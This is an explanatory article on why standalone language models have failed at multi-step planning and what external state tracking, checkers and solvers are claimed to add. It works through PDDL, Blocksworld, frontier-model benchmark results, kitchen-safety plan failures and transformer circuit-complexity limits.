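# Why standalone language models fail as multi-step planners, and what external state tracking is claimed to add

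## What a valid plan requires and what external state means

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one, as in routing deliveries, scheduling a factory or booking a trip. Conventional planning programs search for such a sequence using a formal description of the task. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can instead take a request in ordinary language and write a plan as text. Researchers disagree about how reliable these plans are and why some fail.

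*ALAS* (Geng and Chang, 2025), a paper on a planning system built at Stanford University, argues that language models working alone often write incomplete or inconsistent plans, violate constraints and struggle to revise a plan when conditions change. It attributes these failures partly to the lack of external state, without which a model "cannot reliably track commitments, causal dependencies, or temporal constraints", so errors spread from one reasoning step to the next.

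A commitment, in this claim, is something already promised, booked or done, such as a paid hotel night, which later planning must respect or explicitly undo. A dependency links a step to another step whose result it needs, as unloading a truck depends on loading it first. Temporal constraints are deadlines, durations and requirements of order. External state is a record of these that a program keeps outside the model and reads back when needed. Errors cascade when later steps rely on a mistaken state. If a planner mistakes which city the truck is in at step four, it will probably get steps five to ten wrong as well, even if its reasoning from there on is faultless.

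Geng and Chang name four causes of failure: models approve their own plans, lose information in long texts, favour probable continuations over feasible ones, and do not keep track of state. A failed plan is therefore not by itself evidence for any one of them. *ALAS* (Chang and Geng, 2025), the first paper on the same system, also listed "lack of persistent state" among four deficits and called language models "stateless by design".

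### What makes a plan valid

Suppose a truck and a parcel are both in Paris, and the parcel has to reach London. The solution is to load the parcel, drive to London, and unload it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much the same example to introduce the standard vocabulary.

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. In this example, the truck and the parcel are in Paris, and a road connects Paris to London. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it adds or removes. Loading requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same city; afterwards the parcel is in the truck and no longer in the city. The goal is one or more facts that must hold at the end.

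Researchers usually write all this in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file describes the kinds of object and the possible actions, and a task file gives the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The drive action might look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect       (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
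```

The words with question marks are blanks that a plan fills in, so that one definition covers every truck and every pair of cities. The task file then needs little more than this:

```
(:init (at truck1 paris) (at parcel1 paris) (connected paris london))
(:goal (at parcel1 london))
```

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the usual mathematical definition of a valid plan. A task consists of states $S$, actions $A$, an initial state $s_0$, a set of goal states $G$, and a transition function $\gamma$. If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, $\gamma(s,a)$ is the next state; otherwise it is undefined. A plan $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ is executable if every $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$ is defined, and valid if $s_T$ also belongs to $G$.

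A plan can be executable without being valid. "Load, drive" is executable, but it leaves the parcel in the truck, so it is not valid. "Drive, load, unload" has the right three actions in the wrong order, and it fails at the second because the truck is already in London while the parcel is still in Paris.

The definition also gives a procedure for checking a plan. A checker starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then compares the final state with the goal. VAL, the validation program that both research groups use, does this and reports the first failing step along with its unmet preconditions. The procedure is mechanical, and the work grows with the length of the plan.

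Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. If ten actions are possible at every point, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of twenty steps, while checking any one of them takes twenty steps. Clever search avoids most of that work, but not in every case. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the task, and no known method solves every instance quickly. Because checking a plan is so much easier than finding one, it can make sense to have an unreliable planner propose plans and a simple program verify them.

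### How a language model writes a plan

A language model has no loop like the one VAL runs. It reads a text, up to a maximum length called the context window, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It then adds a likely one and repeats the process with the longer text. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt as supplying the initial state and the goal, while the model has to simulate the later states implicitly. After "load, drive", the text doesn't record that the parcel is now in a truck in London, so the model must work that out again from the steps so far whenever a later step depends on it.

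A model can write the state into its own context as reasoning text. If it first writes "the truck is now in London with the parcel on board", later tokens can draw on that sentence. The text is something like a record, but only the model maintains it, and no program corrects a wrong entry.

How much step-by-step prompting helps seems to depend heavily on the model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four older models, none of them trained for long reasoning, 40 solvable tasks described in plain language. GPT-4o solved 23 when it answered directly and 31 when prompted to think step by step first. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 10 to 9. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so GPT-4o's gain is suggestive at best.

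Models trained to reason at length solve far more planning tasks than models without that training. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in the style of a planning competition and gave each model one attempt per task, without tools. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the training for reasoning is the likely reason for the jump, though the two models also differ in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved 245, while the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, and the preconditions of every action held even though the model had no external record of the state.

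That is hard to reconcile with an unqualified statement that models cannot track causal dependencies unaided. It bears much less on the rest of Geng and Chang's claim, because those tasks came with a complete formal description, nothing changed partway through, and they involved no deadlines or durations.

Published results on planning come from three arrangements, which are easy to mix up:

- A model answers at once, so that the plan is the first thing it writes.
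- A reasoning model writes a long working text and then the plan, still without tools.
- A program calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. Such a system is an agent.

In standalone planning, the request is the only information the model gets, whether it answers immediately or reasons first without tools. An agent can also observe its environment between steps, and its failures may come from the program around the model as well as from the model. Much of the early evidence for the claim concerns standalone models from 2024 and early 2025, some of which did no long reasoning.

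The word "stateless" also has two meanings. Chang and Geng (2025) write in *SagaLLM*, an earlier paper on a related system, that language models process each interaction independently and have no native way to sustain state from one to the next. Taken literally, this is true but fairly harmless, because a chat program can send the earlier conversation along with each new message. The second meaning, which is contested, is that models don't use the history dependably even when all of it is in the context window. Only experiments can settle whether that is true, and the answer may differ from one generation of models to the next.

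### Records, checkers and solvers

Developers who want more reliable plans can add three quite different things to a model.

A record stores facts and returns them to the model. In the delivery example, it would store the line "truck1: London" and show it to the model before the next step. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, lists partial plans and execution checkpoints among the things worth storing this way, because they are lost when the context window resets. A record does not block invalid steps, so if the model proposes to unload in Paris, the step goes through even though the record holds the correct location.

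A checker tests a proposed plan and reports errors. It would catch the unloading in Paris but would not suggest what to do instead. A checker is called sound if it never passes an invalid plan. VAL is sound with respect to the PDDL description it receives, but a second language model used as a reviewer is not guaranteed to be.

Given the two files above, a conventional planner would find the three steps, and the language model would only have to translate the request into PDDL.

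In practice, these categories overlap. A checker must compute the state after every step, so it contains a temporary record, and a solver tests preconditions as it searches. Developers also tend to combine them. *StateAct* (2026), an agent program for long computer tasks, keeps a record in the form of a checklist, which it stores outside the message history and re-inserts at every turn. A separate gate inspects the saved data before the agent may finish; in one calendar task, it found that the calendar held only 8 of 14 events. The system in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a checker with a solver, the planner Fast Downward. Geng and Chang's ALAS combines a log, a validator and a repair procedure.

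When a bundle like that outperforms a bare model, the comparison alone cannot show which part caused the improvement. Removing the parts one at a time would help, but Geng and Chang tested only one variant without the validator and another without repair, and none without the log. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) has a cleaner design. In one experiment, it adds a list of all the constraints disclosed so far to the model's input at each turn, to separate the difficulty of remembering constraints from the difficulty of planning under them.

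A record also helps only if the agent consults it. In the agent half of their study, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran the same four models in a simulator that kept the exact current state and returned it on request. The agents requested it before only 7.3% of their actions. The best agent, again using GPT-4o, solved 16 of the 40 tasks, about half as many as GPT-4o had solved by writing the whole plan in advance. A single inapplicable action ended the attempt, but an agent could always have planned first and then acted, so the environment did not make the drop inevitable.

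### The family dinner problem

Chang and Geng use a Thanksgiving dinner near Boston, from their benchmark *REALM-Bench* (2025), as a test case for several of these questions. It is small enough to check by hand but, unlike the parcel example, includes durations, people acting at the same time, and a condition that must hold continuously for hours.

Dinner is at 18:00. Everyone must be home by then, with the food ready.

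- Sarah, the mother, is the host and is already at home.
- James, the father, lands at Boston airport at 13:00 and must rent a car.
- Emily, the sister, lands at 14:30 and needs someone to fetch her from the airport.
- Michael, the brother, arrives at the house by car at 15:00.
- Grandma needs someone to fetch her from her home in the suburbs.
- The turkey takes four hours in the oven and the side dishes take two hours to prepare.
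- Someone must be at home for as long as the oven is on.
- The drive between home and the airport takes 60 minutes, between the airport and Grandma's 60, and between home and Grandma's 30.

In a more realistic version, Geng and Chang add 30 minutes each for collecting luggage and renting the car, and allow one person to look after the turkey and side dishes together. A DeepSeek model produced the following schedule for that version on its second attempt.

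| Time | Action | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00–14:00 | James lands, collects his luggage and rents a car | 30 + 30 minutes; he can drive from 14:00 |
| 14:00 | Sarah puts the turkey in the oven | She is at home; four hours end at 18:00 |
| 14:00–15:00 | James waits at the airport | No condition to meet |
| 14:30–15:00 | Emily lands and collects her luggage | 30 minutes; she is ready at 15:00 |
| 15:00–16:00 | James drives Emily home | Both are at the airport and he has a car; 60 minutes |
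| 15:00–15:30 | Michael reaches the house and drives on to Grandma's | He has a car; 30 minutes |
| 15:30–16:00 | Michael drives Grandma home | Both are at her house; 30 minutes |
| 16:00–18:00 | Sarah prepares the side dishes | She is at home; two hours |
| 18:00 | Dinner | All five have been home since 16:00; the food is ready |

Every row passes, but the rows do not show whether the oven is always supervised. Supervision is a constraint on the whole plan, not a precondition of any one action, so a checker has to confirm that someone is in the house at every moment between 14:00 and 18:00. Sarah never leaves, so the schedule is valid. If she had gone shopping at 14:30, each of her actions could still have met its own preconditions, but the oven would have been unattended at least until Michael arrived.

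James and Emily could leave the airport, and Michael could leave for Grandma's, as late as 17:00 without delaying dinner. The turkey has no slack, so even one minute after 14:00 is too late.

A valid plan is also not necessarily a good one. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o also produced valid schedules, after one and two revisions respectively, but theirs require four hours of driving in total, while this one requires two. A schedule that roasts the turkey from noon to 16:00 would satisfy every written constraint, but the turkey would be cold by dinner. Standalone models often failed on the harder version of the problem, in which James's flight is delayed to 16:00 after the day is already under way.

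## Plans whose steps cannot be carried out

A plan fails at the first action whose precondition is false when the action is due to be carried out. Researchers have studied this failure mostly in small formal puzzles, especially Blocksworld, where a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. Much of the belief that language models cannot plan comes from 2023 tests of this kind, and results from newer models have overturned a good part of it.

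In Blocksworld, a hand can hold one block at a time. When the hand is empty, it can pick up a block from the table or unstack one from another block, as long as the block it takes is clear (has nothing on top of it). It can then put the block down on the table or stack it on another clear block.

### A failed plan, step by step

Suppose block a is on block b, block d is on block c, and b and c are on the table. The goal is to put c on a. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave this task in PDDL to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Its plan was to unstack a from b, put a down, pick up c and stack c on a.

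| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | a on b, d on c; b and c on the table; a and d clear; hand empty |
| 1. Unstack a from b | a is on b, a is clear, the hand is empty: all true | Hand holds a; d on c; b and c on the table; b and d clear |
| 2. Put down a | The hand holds a: true | d on c; a, b and c on the table; a, b and d clear; hand empty |
| 3. Pick up c | c is on the table: true. The hand is empty: true. c is clear: **false**, because d is on it | The plan fails here |
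| 4. Stack c on a | Never reached | |

The plan reads well, and it would work if d were not on c. But it never mentions d, so a reader has to check the initial state to find the error. A correct plan is just as short: unstack d from c, put d down, pick up c, and stack c on a.

GPT-4's answer closely resembles the solved example in its prompt. In that example, b sat on c and the goal was to put c on b, so moving b freed c. GPT-4 wrote the same four actions with a in place of b, although moving a does not free c. One case cannot show that the model was copying. When the researchers posed the same task in English, with coloured blocks instead of letters, GPT-4 solved it, but used six steps when four were enough.

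### GPT-4 in 2023

Valmeekam and colleagues generated 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, and 200 logistics tasks in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. Each model had one attempt per task. Some prompts described the task in English and others in PDDL, with or without a solved example. The validation program VAL checked every plan.

With English prompts, GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld tasks (206 with an example and 210 without). It solved 28 of the 200 logistics tasks with an example and 15 without. It did worse on Blocksworld with PDDL prompts, solving 75 tasks with an example and 106 without. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, never solved more than 37 Blocksworld tasks or more than one logistics task. The study's headline figure is that, on average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid. That average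 seems to include two disguised versions of Blocksworld, on which GPT-4 did far worse than on the ordinary version.

Fifty people each tried one of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, and 39 found a valid plan. The other 11 all wrote plans with a step that could not be carried out, so people make this mistake too, though less often than language models.

The researchers also graded GPT-4's Blocksworld plans more leniently. In the most lenient version, every action took effect whether or not its preconditions held, and no action made an existing fact false. The failed plan above would pass this test, because c ends up on a if step 3 is allowed to take effect. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still missed the goal, so their errors went beyond unmet preconditions.

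One experiment bears on the idea that models fail because they have no record of the state. The prompt showed GPT-4 a solved example that gave, for each action, the state before it, the reason it was allowed and the state after it. GPT-4 had to write its own plan in the same format. It solved 214 Blocksworld tasks, against 206 with an ordinary example. In one transcript from a disguised version, GPT-4 listed the current state correctly, then chose an action that needed a fact missing from the list just above. It wrote that all the preconditions were satisfied and then declared the plan valid.

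The disguised versions keep the rules of Blocksworld and change only the words. In one, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the condition that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". In the other, random strings of letters and digits replace the names. A conventional planner treats all of these as the same problem. With English prompts and no example, GPT-4 solved 210 tasks with the original words, 1 with the misleading words and 0 with the random strings. Adding an example raised the last two scores to 26 and 12.

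Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models' successful plans probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning should still work when the names change. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the group, later argued that language models should propose plans and external checkers should test them.

The drop shows that GPT-4 relied heavily on the ordinary meaning of words, even in easy tasks. It is less clear evidence that GPT-4 wasn't reasoning. The fifty participants saw only the ordinary version, which 39 of them managed, and fewer would probably have managed the version worded in terms of feasting and harmony.

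### Which errors the plans contained

A plan can be invalid even if every step can be carried out. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) sorted failures into three types: plans with an action whose precondition is false, plans that run to the end without reaching the goal, and plans with an action that does not exist in the task.

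Their detailed counts come from Gemini 1.0 S, a small Google model that they fine-tuned, or trained further, on tasks solved by a conventional planner. They tested it on 500 logistics tasks with three to five packages. One copy had trained on tasks of that size, and another only on tasks with one or two packages.

| Outcome | Trained on 3–5 packages | Trained on 1–2 packages |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 317 | 54 |
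| Precondition false | 57 | 180 |
| Goal not reached | 125 | 237 |
| Non-existent action | 1 | 29 |

In both cases, the most common failure was a plan that ran without error but left something undelivered. Steps that could not be carried out were a minority of the failures, though they tripled when the test tasks were larger than the training tasks. These proportions come from one fine-tuned model in one domain, and an off-the-shelf model's could easily be different.

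Bohnet and colleagues also examined where in a plan violations occurred. They fine-tuned the same model on Blocksworld tasks with three to seven blocks and tested it on tasks with eight to twenty, where 34% of its plans were valid. Most violations occurred in the early steps, as they did in logistics. They suggest that difficult, unfamiliar tasks overwhelm the model, so it makes mistakes from the start.

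A constant error rate could also explain the early clustering. If every step has the same chance $p$ of breaking the plan, the first violation falls on step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^{t-1}p$, which is highest at $t=1$ and decreases from there. Determining whether the error rate itself rises as a plan gets longer requires a different kind of test, such as the corridor puzzles of *SokoBench* (2026).

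The fine-tuning results also weaken the idea that the inability is fixed. Before fine-tuning, Gemini 1.0 S solved 3.7% of Blocksworld tasks with three to seven blocks when given one example. After training on more than 25,000 solved tasks, it solved 96%. Valmeekam and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3 on only 1,000 tasks and reached about 20%. Neither model had an external record of the state. However, the skill did not carry over well to larger tasks, as the logistics counts show.

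### Frontier models against classical planners

All of these tasks were small. The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a widely used benchmark from Valmeekam's group, have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Corrêa and colleagues used tasks with up to 477 blocks, some of which need more than 1,000 steps.

The 360 tasks, 45 per domain, cover eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. All the tasks were new, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist, which included a reminder that each action must be applicable in the state where it occurs. Only plans that passed VAL counted.

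For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three conventional planners on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, did best. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string, which doesn't affect the planners' results, and ran the language models again.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
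|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is small, and the three planners together would solve at least 253 tasks because they are strong in different domains. But a language model that writes a plan directly can now perform in the same range as specialised search programs, which GPT-4 could not.

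The totals hide large differences between domains, each of which has 45 tasks:

| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
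| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with several rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |

The models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu.

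GPT-5's plan of 1,729 steps came from Miconic, a domain in which a lift carries passengers between floors. The lift can take passengers one at a time, going to each passenger's floor, letting them board, and then letting them out at their destination. Each round depends on very little of what came before, so a plan can become extremely long without the planner tracking many changing facts at once. Such a plan still requires hundreds of correct steps in a row, which earlier models could not produce.

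Similarly, in Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacks every block onto the table and then builds the goal from there. Once all the blocks are on the table, they are all clear, so the mistake in the four-block example above cannot occur in the same way. The strategy makes plans longer than necessary but leaves much less state to track.

### Disguised names and newer models

When the names in the tasks were changed, GPT-4 failed nearly all the tasks it had previously solved, GPT-5 about a quarter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6%. The smaller losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are strong evidence against the view that language models only match familiar words.

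Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised domains. Its reasoning text identifies Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules alone, so it may have used strategies remembered from training. It never identified the other four domains. Recognition does not seem to have limited its losses, since the net loss was seven tasks in the recognised domains and seven in the unrecognised ones. Its score on Transport rose by four tasks, which suggests that differences of a few tasks are mostly noise from giving each model a single attempt.

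Solving disguised puzzles takes a lot of text. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, which is not trained for long reasoning, solved 92% of 300 ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 18% of the disguised ones. QwQ-32B, a fairly small open reasoning model, did very well on both, but its correct solutions to the disguised ones typically took 15,000 or 20,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more on disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

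When a model has little room to reason, it again produces plans whose steps cannot be carried out. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed Blocksworld's predicates, the words for facts such as "clear", without changing the underlying tasks. With output capped at 2,048 tokens, the share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5% with the original predicates to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model attempted every task, and the decline came entirely from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions were false.

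This makes it harder to infer why a step failed. The renaming changed neither the changes of state nor the correct plans. If false preconditions become more common when only the vocabulary changes, at least some of these errors come from misreading the rules, and a better record of the state might not fix them.

### What remains of the claim that models cannot plan

The claim that standalone language models fail as multi-step planners is no longer true in general. Given a complete formal description and room to reason, a standalone model can solve hard classical planning tasks, and the 2023 results are best read as findings about that year's models. The newest model Corrêa and colleagues tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have since appeared, so the study's totals may understate what current models can do.

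Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. A conventional planner that cannot solve a task normally returns no plan, while a language model can return an invalid plan that looks just like its valid ones. Corrêa and colleagues therefore checked every plan with the validator VAL. Anyone who uses such a model without a checker needs another way to tell which plans are valid.

The planners also usually needed only seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory just to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. For a task that already exists in PDDL, a conventional planner is nearly always the sensible first choice. A language model becomes more attractive when the request is in ordinary language and nobody has written the formal description.

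The tests also covered only one kind of planning, in which any valid plan is acceptable. They left out temporal planning, where actions have durations and may overlap, as in the family dinner. They also left out numeric planning, where quantities such as fuel or money matter, as in a trip on a budget. Good scores in Blocksworld and Spanner are weak evidence that a model can do either.

The tests also did not require the shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues think conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans, because some of them can guarantee that no shorter plan exists. However, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro tends to produce Blocksworld plans at or near the shortest possible length. It identified which blocks sat on top of each block it needed and cleared those in order. It performed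 worse when the researchers recast the problem as an unfamiliar graph puzzle.

Other tests suggest that the skill is uneven. On *ACPBench Hard*, a set of open-ended questions about states and actions, language models, including reasoning models, often could not identify which actions are possible in a given state. With few exceptions they scored below 65%. A model can score poorly on such questions and still produce valid plans hundreds of steps long, because a question about every possible action requires a complete list, whereas a planner only has to find one useful action at each point and can stay with a routine it handles well.

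*MindTopo* (2026) tested more recent models on puzzles about knots, enclosures and other properties of shape and connection. GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, solved 49.8% of the planning puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that had outscored the classical planners, solved 4.2%. Gemini also scored only 19% on questions about such shapes that required no planning, so its low planning score probably stems at least partly from trouble reasoning about the shapes. Even on the easiest level, GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the planning puzzles, while people solved 99.9%.

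### Plans that run and still spoil the goal

A cook slices raw chicken on a board, fries it, then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step can be carried out, but the meal is unsafe. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls this a latent failure, as opposed to an immediate failure, where an action's precondition is false. Some latent failures can be fixed later, such as forgetting to salt a soup, but others, such as contaminating a salad with bacteria, are irreversible.

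The chicken-and-salad plan is executable, but it misses a goal condition that nobody wrote down. If the task file listed an uncontaminated salad as a goal, and the action definitions included how contamination spreads, VAL would reject the plan. Everyday requests leave out many such conditions.

Lu and colleagues built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, and asked models for complete plans for 100 dishes. Their program runs each plan step by step, checking every precondition and updating the state, including invisible facts such as whether a surface carries bacteria. After the last step, it checks the final state for contaminated food and appliances that are still on.

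The prompt gave the models the objects, the actions and their preconditions. Even so, plans free of any error were rare. Out of 100 plans each, the three strongest models had these numbers with a failure, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a "foresight" prompt, which told the model to work out the state and check for hazards before every step:

| Model and prompt | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
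|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4, foresight | 46 | 38 | 17 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, foresight | 48 | 35 | 20 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, foresight | 76 | 75 | 24 | 21 |

Three open-weight models did worse with the ordinary prompt, under which at least 99 of each model's 100 plans contained a failure. Across all six models, between 29 and 56 plans in 100 had a latent failure.

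In one of GPT-5.4's plans, the cook handles raw bacon, then picks up bread without washing their hands, and leaves the stove on at the end. With the foresight prompt, the model had the cook handle the bread first and turn the stove off. The most common immediate failure was a step that ignored what the cook was already holding, such as grabbing an egg while holding a bowl. Some other failures would hardly matter in a real kitchen, such as opening a refrigerator that is already open, which the simulator counts as a violated precondition.

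These numbers seem to conflict with those of Corrêa and colleagues, since a valid PDDL plan must avoid immediate failures. The amount of reasoning probably explains much of the difference. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning when they used the ordinary prompt. For the foresight prompt, they set GPT-5.4 to high effort and turned on Claude's extended reasoning. Both models improved greatly, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the extra reasoning.

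Gemini 3 Flash and the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 kept the same settings throughout, so their results show the prompt's effect more clearly. DeepSeek's plans with any failure fell from 99 to 74. Gemini's fell only from 83 to 76, and more of its plans contained an immediate failure than before, although the average number of such failures per plan dropped from 1.97 to 1.08. Even with high reasoning effort, more than a third of GPT-5.4's plans contained a step that could not be carried out, so the old failure persists in a setting with many kinds of object and a cook who can hold only one thing at a time.

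Latent failures need to be interpreted more cautiously, because the ordinary prompt didn't mention hygiene or leaving the kitchen safe. Lu and colleagues were therefore partly measuring whether a model's plans met criteria it hadn't been given. When they had GPT-5.4 revise its draft against a checklist that mentioned raw meat, hand washing and appliances, the number of its plans with a latent failure fell from 56 to 14. GPT-5.4 presumably had the relevant knowledge already, since it could fix the problem once the checklist named it.

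Lu and colleagues also split the foresight prompt into its two parts and tested each on GPT-5.4. Tracking the state alone reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures almost unchanged, at 1.13 against 1.11. Hazard checks alone halved latent failures, to 0.55, and barely changed immediate ones. So a record of where everything is and what the cook is holding helps prevent impossible steps, but it doesn't help with the contaminated board unless it also tracks contamination.

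With two agent methods, ReAct and Inner Monologue, GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and the simulator reported the state after each action. Immediate failures fell to 0.06 and 0.28 per plan, but latent failures rose to almost two per plan. The model had averaged 1.11 latent failures when it wrote the whole plan in advance. Lu and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra actions that replanning adds, since each one is another chance for a latent failure, such as touching the bread with unwashed hands.

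## How a language model tracks a changing state unaided

Chang and Geng's phrase "stateless by design" is literally true between calls, because a call does not change the model's weights (the numbers set by training).

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which keep information while they write an answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the standard design, in which each new token can draw on the model's internal results for every earlier token.

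The contested claim, that the state a model keeps is unreliable, is the one that matters for planning. Whether it is true depends on which model is used, what kind of change the model has to track, and how much it can write before answering.

### Five parcels in five bays

Suppose parcels A to E sit in bays 1 to 5, and a worker exchanges the contents of two bays at a time.

| Step | Bay 1 | Bay 2 | Bay 3 | Bay 4 | Bay 5 |
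|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Exchange bays 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Exchange bays 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Exchange bays 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| Exchange bays 1 and 5 | A | D | E | B | C |

Every exchange matters. Someone who misses the second one ends with E, D, A, B, C, which puts two parcels in the wrong bays. The order also matters, because doing the first two exchanges in reverse gives E, B, A, D, C instead of C, B, E, D, A.

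People can track the parcels faster by dividing up the exchanges. One person works out the combined effect of the first two, which move the parcel in bay 3 to bay 1, the one in bay 5 to bay 3, and the one in bay 1 to bay 5. Meanwhile, another person works out the combined effect of the last two, and then they join their results. This takes two rounds of work instead of four. With enough people, 1,024 exchanges take ten rounds and a million take about twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly as exchanges are added, but it has no upper limit.

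### Why a fixed number of layers sets a limit

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from the previous layer's output at earlier positions. The model processes the whole prompt in parallel, so a longer prompt gets more total computation but no more sequential steps. To track the parcels without writing anything down, the model has to complete all the sequential steps within its layers.

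Complexity theory makes this precise using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from its input to its output.

- TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input. Besides the usual AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least $k$ of their inputs are 1.
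- NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes at most two inputs. It contains all of TC0.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC0. Tracking exchanges among five objects is complete for the class NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be converted into it. Such a transformer could therefore track five objects through sequences of any length only if TC0 and NC1 were the same class, and most researchers believe they are not. Tracking four or fewer objects is in TC0.

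Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) extended the result to state-space models in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. Common versions of these models have the same limit as transformers, although they seemed better suited to tracking state because they carry a running summary from token to token.

The group also trained small networks on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while a recurrent network, which updates a memory after each token, needed only one layer at every length. But the transformers also needed extra layers for an easier problem that lies inside TC0. The theorem does not explain those extra layers, which may be partly due to difficulty in learning.

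### What the limit does not cover

The limit depends on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, and on the assumption that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only logarithmically with input length.

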